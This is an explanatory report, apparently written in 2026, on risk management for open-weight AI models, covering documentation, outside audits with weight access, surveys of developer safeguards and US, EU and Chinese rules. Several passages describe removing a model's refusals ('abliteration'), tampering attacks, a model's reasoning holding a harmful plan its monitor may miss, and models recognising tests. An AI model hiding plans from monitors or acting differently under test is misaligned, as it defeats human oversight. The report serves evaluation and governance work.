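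| Outside testers | Who they were, what they could do with the model, how long they had, and who approved their text |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone who downloads Model M can recalculate the checksum to confirm that the published weights are the ones the developer tested.

The three fine-tuning scores are more useful than the final 47 alone because they show that the score was still rising when the money ran out. An expert could reasonably guess that a bigger budget would take it past 50. Readers also need the scoring rule to compare these scores with anyone else's.

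Developers should report every test they ran, including those that gave unfavorable results or broke down. If a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of looking safe on any single test, a developer who runs ten independent tests has a 65% chance of getting at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Readers who see only that result can't tell how many of the other tests contradicted it.

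Some models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may contain a harmful plan even when the final answer looks harmless. Tse and colleagues therefore want model cards to state whether this reasoning is switched on, whether the safety monitor reads all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains. For an open-weight model, the card should add that the monitor works only if the user chooses to run it.

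A developer can publish all this evidence without giving attackers instructions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can give training data that would help an attacker to auditors and governments instead. The developer should post the report with the weights on the hosting site, though the two may be separated when others share the model. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions.

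### Why auditors need the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three types of access for outside auditors. With black-box access, auditors can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access also lets them attack the model more effectively and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, documents, data and internal test results. Because each type allows very different tests, readers can't interpret an audit unless the auditor states which access it had.

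Black-box tests, which only send inputs and read outputs, resemble what most users of a closed model can do. But everyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, so an auditor without the weights can do less with it than any member of the public will be able to do on the day of release. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that black-box tests can't fully assess realistic risks from open-weight models.

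An auditor with the weights can remove the model's refusals itself instead of trusting a copy the developer has altered. It can also run the model without the host's filters and look for internal signs that the model recognises a test. The British and American institutes could do none of this with Kimi K3, because they tested it on Moonshot's own service.

Every copy of the weights given to auditors could leak. This is a serious concern for a closed model. It matters less when the developer plans to publish the weights anyway, but a leak during the audit would still make a decision to withhold the model pointless. The developer can reduce the risk by letting auditors work on its own isolated machines, provided that it doesn't restrict which attacks they run. Fine-tuning a very large model also requires expensive computers, which many auditors don't have, so the developer may need to provide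 them.

Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of this arrangement and alternatives to it, and proposes levels of assurance that would let readers distinguish a brief review from a deep investigation.

Model M's developer decides to wait for an outside audit. It gives the auditor the weights on an isolated machine, a budget of $1 million and one month to work, and agrees in advance that the auditor may publish whatever it finds. The auditor gathers better examples of real attacks, builds a tool that divides the work among several agents, and gets Model M to solve 52 of the 100 exercises.

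Under the plan, a score of 52 means that the developer withholds the weights. Some of its staff object that the 95% interval around 52 runs from about 42 to 62, so the increase from 47 could be luck. They are right about the statistics, but the developer had chosen to apply the limit to the highest score any tester reached, accepting that luck would sometimes count against it. Model M stays on the developer's servers, where the limit is 60. The auditor needed the weights to run this test. Without the test, the developer might have published the model because of its own score of 47.

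### How often developers do this

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families for five kinds of safeguard. The families were released between January and October 2025, each by a different organisation.

| Safeguard | Families that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
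| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tests that tamper with the model | 1 |
| Staged deployment | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

gpt-oss was the only model family with tampering tests. Six families had descriptions of data selection, ranging from a few sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some of these descriptions cover data for later stages of training, and filtering that data probably protects less against tampering than filtering the main training text. Among the image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes, the survey found mentions of selecting data for safety only for FLUX and Wan2.x.

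Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Developers may also have left safeguards out because no effective method existed. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so poor reporting can leave them unaware of safeguards a developer did use.

A later and larger review found a similar lack. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in May, argues that most current tests were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes evaluation approaches suited to open models and checks them against 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Thorough testing matters most for the most capable models, so the count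 doesn't mean that the other 36 families were dangerous.

Some developers have done more since then, including Thinking Machines with Inkling and Z.AI with GLM-5.3. Z.AI's earlier report on GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the five safeguards.

*Apertus 1.5* describes a more complete procedure. For malicious uses, including weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, the developers test the release candidates alongside abliterated copies, which no longer refuse. They test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and include Serbian because a model may behave differently in a language for which it has less training data. Outside testers also get early access. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examines hacking, the government's Spiez Laboratory examines chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus examines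 overall risk.

The stated purpose of the abliterated copies is to confirm that the model lacks dangerous abilities. As with Inkling, though, the published description covers removing refusals but not further training in the dangerous fields.

Developers have few incentives to go further. Casper and colleagues point out that private companies gain little from researching safeguards that a determined user can eventually undo. They also say that some major open-weight developers don't protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder their work.

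### What the law requires

*Beyond the Binary* found in February 2026 that developers and governments had no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release the weights of advanced models. Existing rules differ greatly in how binding they are.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Law, in application since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, including its Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
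| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Law |
| US government review before release | Voluntary for developers |
| White House deadline for hiring outside auditors | Government deadline of December 31 |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposals in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Recommendations from a national standards committee |
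| DeepSeek's release policy; the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Voluntary |

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duties. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first attempt to regulate AI through a binding framework based on risk. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, even if they release the models under an open licence. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues attribute these duties to the Code of Practice, but the Act makes them binding.

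Publishing the weights complicates two of these duties. A developer can protect weights from theft only until it publishes them, and it can report only the incidents it hears about.

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies an open model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification is significant, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Tse and colleagues describe the test as whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A bank that adapts a model to its own documents would probably not meet this test. Someone who removes a model's refusals is a harder case, because the change takes little training but could add a lot of risk. Tse and colleagues write that it is also unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

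In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which could help outsiders check claims about filtering. Another Californian law covers watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. A company that runs a closed model can add watermarks to everything the model produces, but people who run an open model can leave them out or remove them by fine-tuning.

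After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and new laws increasingly include such frameworks in their reporting requirements, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes. These laws give legal weight to voluntary promises that the companies wrote themselves, so a company with a vague framework could have only a vague legal duty. The study assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

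The federal government's testing is voluntary, although the government has pressured some developers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary pre-release review by August 1 and to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones from Meta and Reflection AI. If so, it omits the models for which pre-release review matters most, since the government can still order a company to withdraw a closed model after release.

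*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has also set a deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. An open-weight developer that hires one should give the auditor the weights, or the audit will cover only what a customer could do.

Hashim and colleagues also compare the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from a draft that two House members released in June, which for three years would have overridden state rules on how developers build models.

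| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement suits open weights best, because it applies while the government can still prevent the release. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Courts would have to decide whether that liability covers the actions of open-weight models that strangers have fine-tuned.

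The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wants American companies to publish more weights. Its *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they agree to release capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This could make testing before release routine, but a promised schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators to approve a model on time, so the proposal would need to allow late releases.

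According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese standards committee TC260 calls on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about their security responsibilities and the risks, and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations could help companies that want to use a model responsibly, but criminals could ignore them. DeepSeek's policy goes further because it can lead the company to keep a model private, but DeepSeek wrote the policy and can change it.

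The proposals in Congress could become law after January, when Democrats take control of both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Open models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking skills of the best closed ones. If that continued, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones about a year before most of the rules applied.
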